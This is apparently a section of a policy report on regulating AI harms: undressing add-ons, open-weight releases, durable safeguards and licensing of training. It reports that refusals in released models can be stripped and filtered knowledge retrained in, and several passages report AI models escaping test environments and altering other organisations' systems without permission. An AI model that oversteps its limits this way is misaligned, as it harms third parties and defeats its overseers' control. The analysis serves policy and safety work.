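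Training an add-on is a harder case. If courts measure effort, training that takes 20 photographs and 15 minutes on a home computer does not look significant. Almost any open-weight image model would then fail the test, and its developer would be liable for what strangers do with it. If courts measure the change to the model, new training is significant however little effort it takes, and the developer is not liable when misuse requires teaching the model something it could not do before.

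The second reading fits the recitals better. They say that the bans should not stop companies from developing the technical ability to generate images, and that what counts as a reasonable correction depends on how the developer released the system, with open-source release as an example. But the article itself requires safeguards that "correct observed or reported misuse", and a developer cannot correct copies that people have already downloaded. Courts can use recitals to interpret an article, but not to override it. The European Commission could remove most of the worry by stating that a developer who took adequate precautions at release does not become liable when someone else retrains the model.

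British law poses less legal risk to developers. The government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* factsheet says that the child abuse offence will not criminalise AI developers and is aimed at people who optimise models for abuse. Section 72 does not contain the word "optimise", but no natural reading of it would treat a general model as made for creating abuse images. Under the nudification offence, a prosecutor must first convince the court that a reasonable person would think the developer made or supplied the model for that use. The developer has to prove that it took all reasonable steps only if the prosecutor succeeds.

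British law is also more lenient on carelessness. A company that knows its photo editor will undress anyone on request, and does nothing, could still argue that it made the program for editing photographs. A court might reject this if the company kept selling to people who plainly wanted the program for undressing. The EU rule covers the company whatever its purpose.

### What "made or adapted for" covers

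A tool's purpose is easy to identify when its maker advertises it. It is less obvious for the files that people combine to make harmful pictures, or for models that could help with other kinds of harm.

A general image model is made to draw whatever users describe. It may be able to draw a nude picture of a real person, but that is not its purpose, even if a few abuse images got into the training data by accident. If another company builds an app on the model with a button marked "undress", the app is the tool made for harm. The British offences would apply to the app's maker but not to the model's developer.

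Many people use add-ons for adult nudity to draw invented adults, which is generally lawful. The same file can help make a fake nude of a real woman if a user loads it with her photograph, and nothing in the weights distinguishes the two uses. A prosecutor would need other evidence, such as sample pictures of recognisable people or instructions for uploading a photograph. An add-on that only replaces clothing in existing photographs is a much easier case, because users don't need it to draw invented people nude.

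An actor may order an add-on trained on his own photographs for a film, and a family may want one of a relative for birthday cards. On its own, an add-on trained on ordinary portraits mostly produces more ordinary portraits. When a user loads it alongside an add-on for nudity, the two generate nude pictures of that person, though neither uploader made the complete tool. The British definitions include things that *facilitate* the creation of the images, so they could cover either uploader, but only if that use was the purpose. If somebody trained the file on abuse images of a child, the purpose is plain. If he used a child's holiday photographs, the judgment may depend on whether he posted the add-on to relatives or to a forum for abusers.

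The user who combines the two files is easier to deal with. He has arguably adapted a tool himself, and even if he hasn't, he commits the creation offence once he generates a picture of someone who has not consented.

Uploaders will learn to disguise undressing tools with labels such as "for portraits only". The American ban on tools for breaking copy protection can still apply to disguised tools because it does not depend on design alone. A legislature could do the same for AI tools by listing other evidence of a tool's purpose, including the pictures used to train it and the place where the uploader shared it. Disguise also limits the harm, because casual users cause most of it and cannot find an undressing add-on if nobody dares to describe it as one.

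None of these laws applies to a language model trained further on biology texts, but a legislator might borrow their wording and forbid models "made or adapted for" creating biological weapons. The phrase would cover somebody who strips out a model's refusals, trains it on methods for making germs more infectious, and offers it to a terrorist group. It would rarely help with anyone else, because a vaccine company, a university and a would-be attacker could all train a model on the same published papers, and the resulting models might be identical.

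Sometimes the training goal shows a model's purpose more clearly than the texts do. The researchers who changed MegaSyn to reward toxicity plainly adapted it to propose poisons, but they did so to warn people about the danger. A purpose rule would need a defence for such work, and the prosecutor would then have to argue about motives, as in the Coronado case.

The larger weakness of judging by purpose is that a capable biology model can be dangerous even if its maker meant well. An undressing app does harm because people use it for what it was built to do. But a model that can guide a novice through growing a pathogen could cause harm if just one attacker gets a copy, even if it was built only to help students. The Biological Weapons Convention can rely on purpose partly because germs are scarce, whereas anyone can download a fine-tune from a public repository.

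### Why compute thresholds miss fine-tunes

Computing power is easier to measure than purpose, and the EU already uses it to decide when someone who modifies a model takes on a developer's responsibilities. Under guidelines the European Commission issued in July 2025, a modifier counts as a new provider if the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. This threshold is a guide, not a strict legal limit. Providers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data.

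For a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, one third is 10²⁵. A common estimate is that training takes six operations per *parameter* (one of the numbers in the weights) for each word or word-piece in the training text. Fine-tuning 100 billion parameters on a billion word-pieces, perhaps ten thousand books, therefore takes

6 × 10¹¹ × 10⁹ = 6 × 10²⁰ operations.

That is 0.006% of the threshold. To reach it, the tuner would have to train on about 17 trillion word-pieces, as much text as developers have used to build some leading models from scratch.

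Image add-ons use far less computing power. Training one for 15 minutes on a home graphics card that performs 10¹⁴ operations a second takes about 10¹⁷ operations. If a modifier cannot find out how much computing power went into the original model, the guidelines substitute a threshold of one third of 10²³ operations for an ordinary general-purpose model, or one third of 10²⁵ for one of the most powerful. Even the lower threshold is more than 300,000 times what the add-on uses.

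Lowering the threshold would not solve this. At 10²⁰ operations, the rule would cover a hospital that tunes a large model on its medical records and a publisher that tunes one on Estonian novels, but still miss the undressing add-on. Computing power measures the amount of training, not its subject. People can also change models without training them, by averaging the weights of two existing fine-tunes to merge them or by editing a model's weights directly to weaken its refusals.

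The one-third rule is a reasonable way to spare small modifiers the paperwork of a large developer. The Article 5 bans apply however little computing power somebody used, so they cover a company that sells an undressing system even if it stays below the threshold. The EU has no equivalent ban on dangerous biology models, and a tuner could give a model new skills in that field while staying far below the threshold. A rule for such models would have to rely on testing what the tuned model can do, or on controlling the most dangerous training material.

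## Decide whether to restrict the release of weights

Almost every harmful fine-tune on a public repository began with weights that a developer chose to publish. Once the weights are published, the developer no longer controls who may use the model or on what terms, because everyone with a copy decides that separately and nobody can recall the files.

### The last decision one party makes

A provider can withdraw a hosted model within hours, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. In June 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that a model's release should be "blocked or reversed" if it falls short on safety, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). An open-weight release cannot be reversed, so an unsafe one would have to be blocked beforehand.

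A developer that shares weights with only a limited group may still lose control of them quickly. In February 2023, Meta offered its first Llama model to approved researchers, and about a week later someone posted the weights on 4chan.

Publishing a book is irreversible too, and few people think authors should need permission for it. Irreversibility matters when there is a real chance of learning something later that would have changed the decision. Suppose a model stays useful for 30 months. It brings 10 units of benefit a month on its developer's servers, or 12 as open weights because more people can use it. There is a small chance that after six months people discover a misuse that does 40 units of harm a month. If the developer hosts the model, it takes a month to notice the misuse and then withdraws the model. With open weights, the misuse continues for the remaining 24 months.

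| Developer's choice | Expected value if the chance of misuse is 5% | If it is 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the model hosted | 286.5 | 273 |
| Release the weights at once | 312 | 264 |
| Host for six months, then release if nobody has found the misuse | 332.1 | 316.2 |

Immediate release is better than permanent hosting at 5% but worse at 10%. Waiting is better than both, but only because in this example six months of hosting always reveals the misuse. Some misuses are possible only after people alter the weights, so a developer has to look for those by altering the weights before release. Waiting also gives up more of the benefit of release if the model will be out of date within a year.

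### What open weights offer

Researchers who have the weights can examine a model's internal workings, retrain it, and repeat an experiment years later on the same version. If the model is hosted, they depend on a provider that can change or retire the model or close their accounts. Much of the research on making open models safer also requires open models to test.

Open weights also make AI cheaper. Any company with servers can offer an open model to customers, and the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* (2026) explains that competition among these hosts pushes prices towards the cost of computing. A business can use a cheap specialised model for routine work and pay for a leading hosted one only when it needs to.

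A hospital that runs a model on its own computers doesn't have to send patient records to anyone. The provider of a hosted model can catch abusers only if it can inspect some of what its customers send, so monitoring for abuse reduces customers' privacy.

In June 2026, Legion LegalTech lost the model its legal software ran on because of a letter to another company, which made the value of independence easier to see. Foreign governments and businesses have even more reason to worry about American orders. *Supporting Openness & Safety* (Slater, 2026) includes lasting permission in the case for openness, since the original developer generally cannot take open software away from people who have built on it. Irreversibility, which worries regulators, is therefore one of the main attractions for users.

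Open models can help defenders too. Hugging Face was one of the victims of the OpenAI model that escaped from an internal test. According to The News, the company said it had to defend itself with a Chinese open model because closed models restrict cybersecurity work. Stout (2026) adds in *Open Models, Closed Minds* that a $200-a-month subscription cannot protect billions of devices, whereas open models that run locally could cheaply detect phishing and review logs on that scale.

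Amodei doubts that this advantage extends to every field. In a July statement for Anthropic, he worries that a capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon using widely available materials, while a defence would take years to deploy. The two views are compatible, because a software company can send out a fix in a day, but a government facing a new virus has to develop, manufacture and deliver a vaccine. Giving defenders access is therefore a much better reason to release a model that finds software flaws than one that designs pathogens.

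### How much danger a release adds

A model's ability to answer a dangerous question does not show how much its release would help an attacker. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), by Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues, proposes assessing marginal risk by first identifying a threat, how serious it already is and how well existing defences work, and then estimating the risk that open models add and how easily society could defend against it. The paper found that most earlier studies of misuse had left out at least one of these steps.

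The added danger from releasing weights is clear for sexual deepfakes, because downloadable models produced most of the images that researchers found on 4chan. It is much less certain for biological weapons. MacCarthy (2026) recounts in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* that Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI got an open-weight Chinese model, with its safeguards removed, to answer a question about making poliovirus for an attack. The demonstration does not show that the answer was correct or that a novice could have used it.

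In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Shen Zhou Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 153 novices to work in a laboratory with leading chatbots or with the internet alone. The participants attempted tasks that together resemble the steps for producing a virus. About four people in the chatbot group (5.2%) and five in the internet-only group (6.6%) completed the core sequence. The chatbot group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that chatbots made success about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62.

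The trial is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not have a large effect, at least for novices. It cannot rule out a moderate effect, and the models it tested are now out of date. Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3 in July 2026, and Stout notes that even sceptics consider it about as capable as the best public models of early 2026. A downloaded model may therefore now be more capable than any chatbot in the trial.

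Comparing each release only with existing models can miss a large increase in risk that builds up gradually. If ten releases in a row each add 5% to what an attacker can do, none looks alarming, but together they add 63%. A regulator should therefore compare a new model both with the latest open models and with a fixed baseline, such as what people could do with textbooks and a search engine.

### Safeguards that survive release

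People who have the weights can remove ordinary safeguards, such as refusal training. More durable methods try to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model.

In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien and colleagues trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, after removing texts that could help someone make a biological weapon from the training data. They flagged documents containing telltale terms, then used a classifier to decide which of those to remove. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training. Compared with models trained on unfiltered data, the filtered models did much worse on questions about dangerous biology and about as well on unrelated subjects.

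The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the material that had been removed from their training data. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of this training, on 300 million word-pieces of text, which was over ten times better than safeguards added after training. But that much training takes only about 1.2 × 10¹⁹ operations, which a home graphics card could do in about 35 hours. Collecting the text, equivalent to 3,000 books on the right subjects, may be a bigger obstacle than the computing.

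Filtering also failed when the researchers put the missing information in the prompt, because the models could still reason about it. An attacker with the right papers could therefore get help from a model that wasn't trained on them. Filtering is most useful against people who don't know what to look for. It is also hard to apply to cybersecurity, because repairing a flaw takes much the same knowledge as exploiting it.

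Another approach confines dangerous knowledge to one part of a model so that the developer can delete that part before release. In a small experiment in late 2025, researchers working with Anthropic removed knowledge of biology from a model trained on Wikipedia. An attacker needed seven times as many training steps to restore that knowledge as they did when it was removed with an older method. Amodei's statement also describes later research by AE Studio and Anthropic on modular training as promising. This work has not yet shown that a developer could reliably remove dangerous knowledge from a leading model while preserving its general scientific ability.

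A developer can also measure what a determined attacker might achieve. Before OpenAI released its gpt-oss models in August 2025, Eric Wallace and colleagues at the company tried to make the larger one dangerous. They trained it on biology tasks with a web browser and on hacking exercises in a coding environment, as they describe in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025). The altered model still did worse in both fields than o3, a hosted OpenAI model that the company had rated below its "High" danger level. It may have exceeded existing open models in biology, but not by much. OpenAI considered these results when it decided to release the weights.

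This is the right kind of test for an irreversible decision because it measures the model attackers could make, not just the one the developer publishes. But the company had a conflict of interest, since it wanted to release the model and also chose how hard to attack it. Later attackers may also have better tools. An outside tester with enough computing power should repeat the work, and the developer should leave a margin between the worst result and the danger level.

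Tests before release also need to cover what a model might do without a malicious user. MacCarthy recounts that during a security test Meta's hosted model Muse Spark 1.1 reached the internet through a contractor's error and altered another company's systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of the next version, Muse Spark 1.2. Meta could fix a hosted model after such an incident, but it could not make everyone who had downloaded a model's weights install the fix.

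### What governments have done

In July 2024 the NTIA advised the US government to monitor open-weight models without restricting them. It found too little evidence to justify restrictions, but did not rule out restricting future models. It recommended that officials gather evidence, compare it with thresholds set in advance, and act if a model crossed them.

Six months later, in January 2025, the Commerce Department issued a rule that required a licence to export the weights of some closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. It exempted weights that a developer had already published, and closed models less capable than the best open one, because a licence cannot keep a public file in the country. But this also meant that a company that needed a licence to send its weights to one foreign data centre could avoid the rule by publishing them. In May 2025, two days before companies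 had to comply, Commerce announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it.

By 2026 American officials were more interested in testing. MacCarthy says the administration's voluntary safety review apparently leaves out open-weight models, both Chinese and American. Conner (2026) reports in *The Many Open Questions* that, as of October, the government had still not published its framework for AI models. Conner calls the framework de facto licensing and says it remains unclear which models it covers.

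The EU regulates the most powerful open models more strictly than smaller ones. Under the AI Act, developers of general-purpose models can skip some technical documentation, but not their other duties, if they publish the weights and certain other information under a free and open-source licence. The exemption doesn't apply to models that pose *systemic risk*, which the Act presumes when training used more than 10²⁵ operations. Developers of these models must test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents, whether or not the weights are public.

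Guidelines from the European Commission also narrow what counts as open source. A licence that forbids commercial use or limits the number of users does not qualify. Meta's Llama licence, which requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for permission, seems to fail that test.

California's AI Transparency Act, which took effect in August 2026, requires large providers of image, video and audio generators to put machine-readable marks in their systems' output. Starting in January 2027, a 2025 amendment bars websites that offer weights for download from knowingly offering a generator that omits the marks. *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1*, from Senator Becker's office, describes a further bill, SB 1000, as a way to keep the law current. A version of the bill before the state Assembly in August 2026 would have removed the threshold of a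 million monthly users, giving a hobbyist who shared an image fine-tune much the same duties as Google.

That version did make allowances for open developers. They would not have had to monitor what licensees did with a model, and most duties applied only as far as technically feasible. It did not specify what is feasible when anyone with the weights can delete the step that adds the marks.

California lawmakers were more careful with a separate law on age checks. Slater reports that they revised it so that distributors of operating systems would not count as providers if their licences let people copy, modify and redistribute the software. Slater's general principle is that duties should depend on what a person knows and controls. Under that principle, a developer who releases weights would not have to police strangers' copies, but would still have to test the model before publishing it,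 because at that stage the developer has full control of it.

China may gain more control over the release of weights than the United States has. On 16 October 2026 it published a draft list of 23 AI technologies subject to export control. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers, and offers simplified licensing for open-source exports. If officials treat the first publication of a new model as an export, Chinese developers could need permission to release its weights, though the procedure would be simpler than for other exports.

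### The argument over open weights in 2026

The release of Kimi K3 set off the summer's dispute. Six days later, a White House adviser accused Moonshot of building the model by distilling Anthropic's Fable on a large scale, and reports suggested that officials might ban American companies from using Chinese open models. On 24 July a group of companies replied with an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which had more than 270 signatories by 3 August. According to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026), Google and OpenAI signed the letter even though they mostly sell access to closed models, but Anthropic did not sign.

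The signatories accept that a developer loses control of weights after release and that altered versions are hard to trace. But they argue that closed models also fail, sometimes in ways that outsiders cannot see, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure. They want the government to give startups and researchers more computing power and to avoid "premature restrictions".

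Many signatories would profit from this. Tom's Hardware (2026) points out that buyers who run open models on their own machines generally have no in-house alternative to Nvidia's chips. Anthropic has the opposite interest, because free models compete with the ones it sells. These interests don't make either side's arguments wrong, but they are a reason to prefer independent tests to either side's predictions.

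Amodei rejects a ban in his reply. He calls open models without dangerous capabilities a public good, and says that barring American businesses from using Chinese models would not stop attackers, who are unlikely to be legitimate businesses. He wants testing before release to be mandatory for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed.

This is closer to the industry letter than the public quarrel suggested, but the agreement may end the first time a model fails a test. MacCarthy notes that mandatory reviews cannot be enforced unless the government can ban a model that fails. The same test can also produce different results for open and closed models. If a model could help somebody make a pathogen, a provider that kept the weights private might pass by filtering answers and monitoring accounts, but a developer who wanted to publish the same weights could not rely on either safeguard.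 Equal testing would then restrict the release of the most dangerous models' weights. That restriction seems justified, but supporters of equal testing should acknowledge it.

Arpit Gupta and colleagues at the Manhattan Institute want to encourage open-weight releases. Leading laboratories have asked Congress for an antitrust *safe harbour*, which would legally protect competitors that cooperate against security threats. Gupta and colleagues would limit it to laboratories that promise to release capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after independent risk evaluations. That would give American businesses an alternative to Chinese models. According to the institute, independent testers found the Chinese models much easier to manipulate into ignoring their safeguards.

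A promised release schedule puts pressure on the evaluators. If a laboratory will lose a valuable legal protection unless it releases a model by June, everyone involved has a reason to find the model safe. The agreement would need to let a laboratory keep its protection when a model fails its safety evaluation, perhaps by releasing a weaker one.

Stout argues that restrictions on weights mostly shift risk rather than reduce it. The accusations against Moonshot concerned deceptive access to Anthropic's servers and smuggled chips, so a ban on open weights would not address the alleged wrongdoing and would protect closed developers from the consequences of their own poor security. Stout also cites a study of American export controls on China from 2007. Imports of the targeted goods fell at first, but the affected Chinese firms and their suppliers then spent more on research and filed more patents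 in the same technologies.

Those objections are strong against a release rule meant to prevent theft or competition, but weaker against one meant to reduce biological danger. Stout would have providers watch for abuse on their servers, but no provider can watch somebody who runs downloaded weights at home.

### Whether foreign releases make national rules futile

If Chinese developers keep publishing capable models, an American rule on release may remove only the American ones. Tony Peng, a reporter quoted by MacCarthy, says that published weights spread worldwide in minutes, so a US ban would stop honest companies and researchers while attackers downloaded the files.

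MacCarthy answers that attackers would still need to get the weights from a site like Hugging Face or run them on a cloud company's servers, and that American law can reach both. He compares a ban to laws on guns and abuse images, which reduce harm even though some people break them.

He overstates how much attackers depend on those companies. Mistral distributed a model over BitTorrent, and Alibaba runs a large repository in China. People can also pass on copies by hand. But he has a good point about the largest models. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at half a byte each, fills 500 gigabytes, while a very good home graphics card holds about 32. Running it at a useful speed would take about 16 such cards, so many people would rent computers instead. A cloud company could refuse to offer the model and could check the identity of customers who rent that much equipment.

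Checking what customers run on rented computers would be more intrusive, and many pay for cloud services partly because the provider does not check. The obstacle also shrinks as developers fit similar abilities into smaller models, and an attacker could use a foreign cloud company.

MacCarthy is therefore largely right about volume harm, since most businesses and casual users would probably stop using a model if Hugging Face and the main cloud companies dropped it. Peng is closer to the truth about single-holder harm, because one determined group needs only one copy and somewhere to run it. A national rule can still prevent single-holder harm when the domestic developer is ahead of everyone else, because releasing its model would give attackers something they cannot get abroad. Once a foreign developer has published an equally dangerous model, blocking the domestic one achieves almost nothing.

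A domestic developer's lead may last only a few months. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) concludes that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints, though developers lose control of a model's weights once they publish them. A longer-lasting solution requires agreement with China. MacCarthy and Amodei both think limited cooperation is possible because a pandemic would harm China too. MacCarthy would also require both open and closed models to undergo safety testing before entering the American market, to give Chinese developers a reason to accept testing.

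American policy has so far focused more on who uses Chinese models than on who publishes weights. In November the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) released a joint report finding that Chinese open models were already widely used across the American economy and that much of this use was hard to track. Its recommendations include building an American alternative and finding out which models organisations run. A bill that advanced in September would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones (The Star, *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race*, 2026). *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that the government had not put Chinese open-weight developers on its export blacklist by mid-October. Such a listing would restrict what Americans could send to those companies, but would not stop anyone from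 downloading their models.

### Whether weights are speech

If weights are speech, requiring an American developer to get permission before publishing them looks like a prior restraint. Courts have protected some source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas.

Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argues that weights differ from source code. A programmer can read source code and understand the method, but nobody can read billions of numbers that way, and the main use of weights is to make a machine do something. An object doesn't become speech because people can learn from it, just as a padlock isn't speech even though taking it apart may be the best way to learn how it works.

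Rozenshtein allows two exceptions. A government could not ban a video game just because people can't read its object code, since players have a right to the game itself. Likewise, a restriction on weights might violate users' rights if it stopped them from using a model. He thought this would seldom matter because most people use hosted models, but that reasoning looks weaker after the Fable 5 shutdown. The second exception is for someone who publishes weights mainly as a protest. The government could still restrict that if it had an important reason unrelated to the message and limited no more speech than necessary.

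Paradis (2024), in *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment*, disputes the comparison of weights to instructions. He says the program that runs a language model contains instructions, but the weights are data representing an enormous collection of human writing. Developers choose the writing and decide how much influence each part should have. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court said compiling other people's speech can be expressive, even when a company does it on a huge scale with algorithms. Paradis therefore thinks laws on making or releasing language models should face strict scrutiny. His argument does not cover models of proteins or board games.

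Paradis also doubts that speech has to be readable to be protected. Nobody can read the pits on a music CD without a machine, but the music is still protected. A model trained only on Fox News transcripts would answer differently from one trained on MSNBC transcripts, so the weights carry a point of view that somebody chose.

The CD is an imperfect comparison because it plays back the recording, while a model mostly produces text that was not in its training data. Developers rely on this difference in copyright cases, as Stability AI did against Getty Images. They can consistently say that weights contain no copies yet still reflect editorial choices. But the less of the original writing the weights preserve, the less they resemble an anthology. Paradis's argument is strongest against a law aimed at a model's opinions, and weaker against a rule triggered by a laboratory test of whether the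 model can help grow a virus.

Another essay in Lawfare takes a middle position, treating general AI systems as tools that people can use for expression or for other purposes, such as designing proteins. On this view, the First Amendment protects such tools, but less strongly than speech itself. Courts seem most likely to adopt this position. The Third Circuit's 2026 ruling on gun files also helps the government, because it requires publishers to explain what their code expresses. A university that posts weights so other scientists can study them could probably give a better explanation than Defense Distributed did.

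### How to license a release

Mark and Scher (2025) conclude in *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* that the First Amendment need not prevent the government from licensing AI models, but that administrative law and due process also limit what the government can do. The government would have to define clearly when a developer acquires a legal interest in its model. A company that has spent hundreds of millions of dollars on a model it was free to publish has a better claim to a hearing than one that always knew it would need a licence.

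Officials also need a statute that authorizes the restriction. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, finds that a series of Supreme Court rulings has left the federal government only a narrow path to regulating open-weight models. Since 2024, for example, judges have not had to defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous law. An agency would therefore run a considerable risk of losing in court if it applied an export statute written for machine parts to freely downloadable weights. Stout adds that a ban under emergency economic powers would conflict with the exemption for informational materials, which helped block parts of the government's action against TikTok in 2020.

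In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights are speech and recommends building First Amendment protections into any licensing scheme regardless. This is sensible even for a government that expects to win in court, because the protections give developers a fair process and may allow the scheme to survive if courts decide that weights are speech.

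The best-known protections are the short deadlines and quick court review that the judges in *Bernstein* took from *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case. *Freedman* also limits any restraint before the court decides to preserving the existing situation.

These requirements suit weights well because delay and release have such different consequences. A developer allowed to publish after a month's wait has lost a month, but if the developer publishes first and the government wins a month later, the court can no longer prevent the release. The case against *The Progressive* collapsed in much the same way once a newspaper had printed the same information. This justifies a short automatic pause, but not an open-ended one, which would let every refusal begin as a temporary delay.

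Developers should need a licence only for models that might exceed the abilities of the best ones already public, so that universities and small companies never have to apply. The developer would submit the results of worst-case tests in a few published categories, such as help with pathogens, and an independent laboratory would repeat the tests. Officials would then have perhaps 30 days to approve the release or ask a judge to block it. To block it, they would have to show how releasing the weights would remove a real obstacle for an attacker, in a closed hearing if the evidence itself were dangerous. A refusal should lapse once somebody else has published a model with the same abilities, because it would no longer keep those abilities from attackers.

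## Decide whether to restrict training

Requiring a licence to release weights does not affect a model that its developer keeps private. Thieves can still copy such a model, and it can do damage while the company is testing it. Some legislators and AI executives therefore want rules that apply when training starts, or when a company first uses a new model in its own work.

### Reasons to act before release

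Anyone who steals a model's weights can run it without the filters and monitoring on the developer's servers. This risk begins during training, because developers save partly trained copies, and a late copy may be almost as useful as the finished model. In November 2026 Anthropic said it had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company mainly wanted time to secure the weights and improve the model's *alignment*, meaning how reliably it does what its developers intend. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said no security incident had prompted the delay.

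A model can also cause trouble when no one has stolen it and no customer is using it. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, counts four cases in which Anthropic's models reached the internet from test environments and got into other organisations' systems without permission. Meta and OpenAI have disclosed similar incidents.

A regulator who waits until a model is released may never see the most dangerous ones. VandeHei and Allen (2026) report in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic believe their companies can no longer safely release their most powerful internal models, and that some want to stop training new ones. A rule on training would also cover few companies, since perhaps twenty at most can train models near the frontier.

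### Reasons to wait

Nobody can test a model that doesn't exist yet. Developers can forecast fairly well how accurately a larger model will predict text, but they are much worse at forecasting which skills it will have. An official who forbids a training run is therefore giving up benefits to prevent harms before anyone has observed either. The same skill, such as finding flaws in software, often produces both.

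By Anderljung and Hazell's calculation, an outright ban on training is as hard to defend as withdrawing a finished model, since both stop every good use along with every misuse. Conditions on training are much easier to justify. Requiring a company to secure its weights adds expense and perhaps a few weeks' delay, but the public still gets the model.

Compliance costs weigh more heavily on small companies. If compliance costs $5 million a year, a company with $500 million in revenue spends 1% of it, while one with $10 million spends half. Ostrowski (2024) argues in *Regulating Machine Learning Open-Source Software* that rules on development would concentrate power in a few large companies. His example is a nonprofit that must get permits and pay for audits before it can publish an image model.

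### Where existing duties begin

The EU, California and New York all decide which models their rules cover based on the computing power used in training, but most of the duties begin after training.

| Law | When training starts | During internal use | At release | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, above 10²⁵ operations | Notify the European Commission; begin assessing serious risks | Continue assessing and reducing risks, if the model is meant for the market | Test and document the model; report serious incidents | In force |
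| California's SB 53, above 10²⁶ | No separate duty | Assess the risk of catastrophe; secure the weights; send summaries to the state | Publish a report on the model | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act, above 10²⁶ | No separate duty | Much as in California | Much as in California | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| California's SB 1047, above 10²⁶ and $100 million | Secure the model; write a safety protocol; be able to shut the model down | Assess the model first; no use if the risk is unreasonable | No release if the risk is unreasonable | Vetoed in September 2024 |

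An EU developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold or learning that a model will pass it, so the notice may arrive before training ends. But the AI Act exempts research and development done before a model reaches the market. A company that trained a model only for its own use could argue that the duties never applied to it. The Commission can restrict a model's availability on the European market or withdraw it, and has been able to fine developers since August 2026. It cannot stop a training run.

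SB 53's main duties fall on companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish and follow a safety framework, and they normally report to the state on internal use every three months. These duties address the incidents at Anthropic and OpenAI better than a rule on release would, though each company assesses itself. The definition of a reportable incident is weaker. As enacted in 2025, the law counts a theft of weights only if it causes death or injury, when a report is much less useful as an early warning.

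The New York legislature first passed a bill that would have banned companies from releasing models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Later amendments removed that provision and brought the law close to California's. New York will give companies 72 hours to report an incident, while California usually allows 15 days.

SB 1047 came closest to regulating training itself. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it because it focused on the largest and most expensive models, when smaller specialised ones could be just as dangerous. His point holds for undressing tools and perhaps for some biology models, but a law on theft and internal accidents at the largest developers doesn't also have to cover them.

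### Amodei's proposal and the objections

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines a much stricter law. Companies would have to assess the risks each time they started training a new frontier model or using it internally. Government agencies, or testers they license, would examine the models, and outside evaluators would work inside each company with roughly an employee's access. If the risk to the public was unacceptable, the government could block training, internal use or release under a defined procedure meant to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. In *AI*, a newsletter post about the essay, Parekh (2026) calls this "something close to a license to train".

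Amodei also proposes that companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to improve the abilities of later ones. He wants to prevent *full recursive self-improvement*, in which each model builds its successor without human intervention or understanding. Anthropic is trying a 14-day waiting period itself.

The waiting period restricts how a company uses a finished model, so testers would have that model to examine. Evaluators with access to the company's records could check compliance, but the law would have to define what counts as using the model to improve a later one. An engineer who asks the new model to fix a bug in the training software is arguably doing that.

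Lifland (2026), of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, estimates the effects in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. A wait of 60 to 90 days would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. Anthropic's 14-day version, if the company kept it up, would postpone the first by about two weeks and the second by about four. The six-week delay in training would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, although Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. These are median results from a very uncertain model, and the group wants a pause. The ranking is still plausible, because a company that delays one training run can continue research with its existing models.

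The group thinks Amodei's plan is too weak. It believes that making the risk very small would take many years, much longer than the American lead over China, so a domestic slowdown would not be enough without an international agreement. Amodei opposes a pause because he thinks it is infeasible and would let authoritarian states build powerful AI first.

They also disagree about what to limit. In September Amodei suggested either capping the computing power that companies spend on improving their models or blocking models that reach certain capabilities without matching safeguards. He now prefers the second, Parekh explains, because it rewards companies for making models safer. Lifland prefers the cap. A cap is easier to check, but it treats careful and careless companies alike. Capability thresholds track the danger more closely, but nobody can measure a capability before training is well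 under way, so the government would have to stop a run partway through or refuse the next one because of what the last model could do.

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, calls the plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that large companies can afford to follow but startups can't. VandeHei and Allen quote him arguing that big laboratories can absorb the fixed costs, particularly if they sell a single family of models, but that the plan does not work for the many small custom models businesses now use.

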